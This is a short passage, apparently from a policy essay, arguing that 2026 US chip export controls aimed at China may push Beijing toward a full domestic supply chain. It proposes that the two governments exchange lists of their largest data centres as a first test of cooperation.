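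The measures adopted in 2026 have a different drawback, because Washington designed them to keep chips from China. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that supporters of the Match Act expect the act to make it harder for China to develop its own advanced chips. It probably would for some years, but it also gives Beijing a stronger reason to build a complete supply chain. If China succeeded, Barnett's second measure would have failed. A halt would then depend on Beijing admitting inspectors to Chinese factories after years of American attempts to hold its industry back.

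Tracking could serve both purposes if the two governments shared some of the results. The United States could offer China a list of its largest data centres in exchange for China's own, without selling it any more chips. The offer would require little of the United States and would be a first test of whether Beijing was willing to cooperate.
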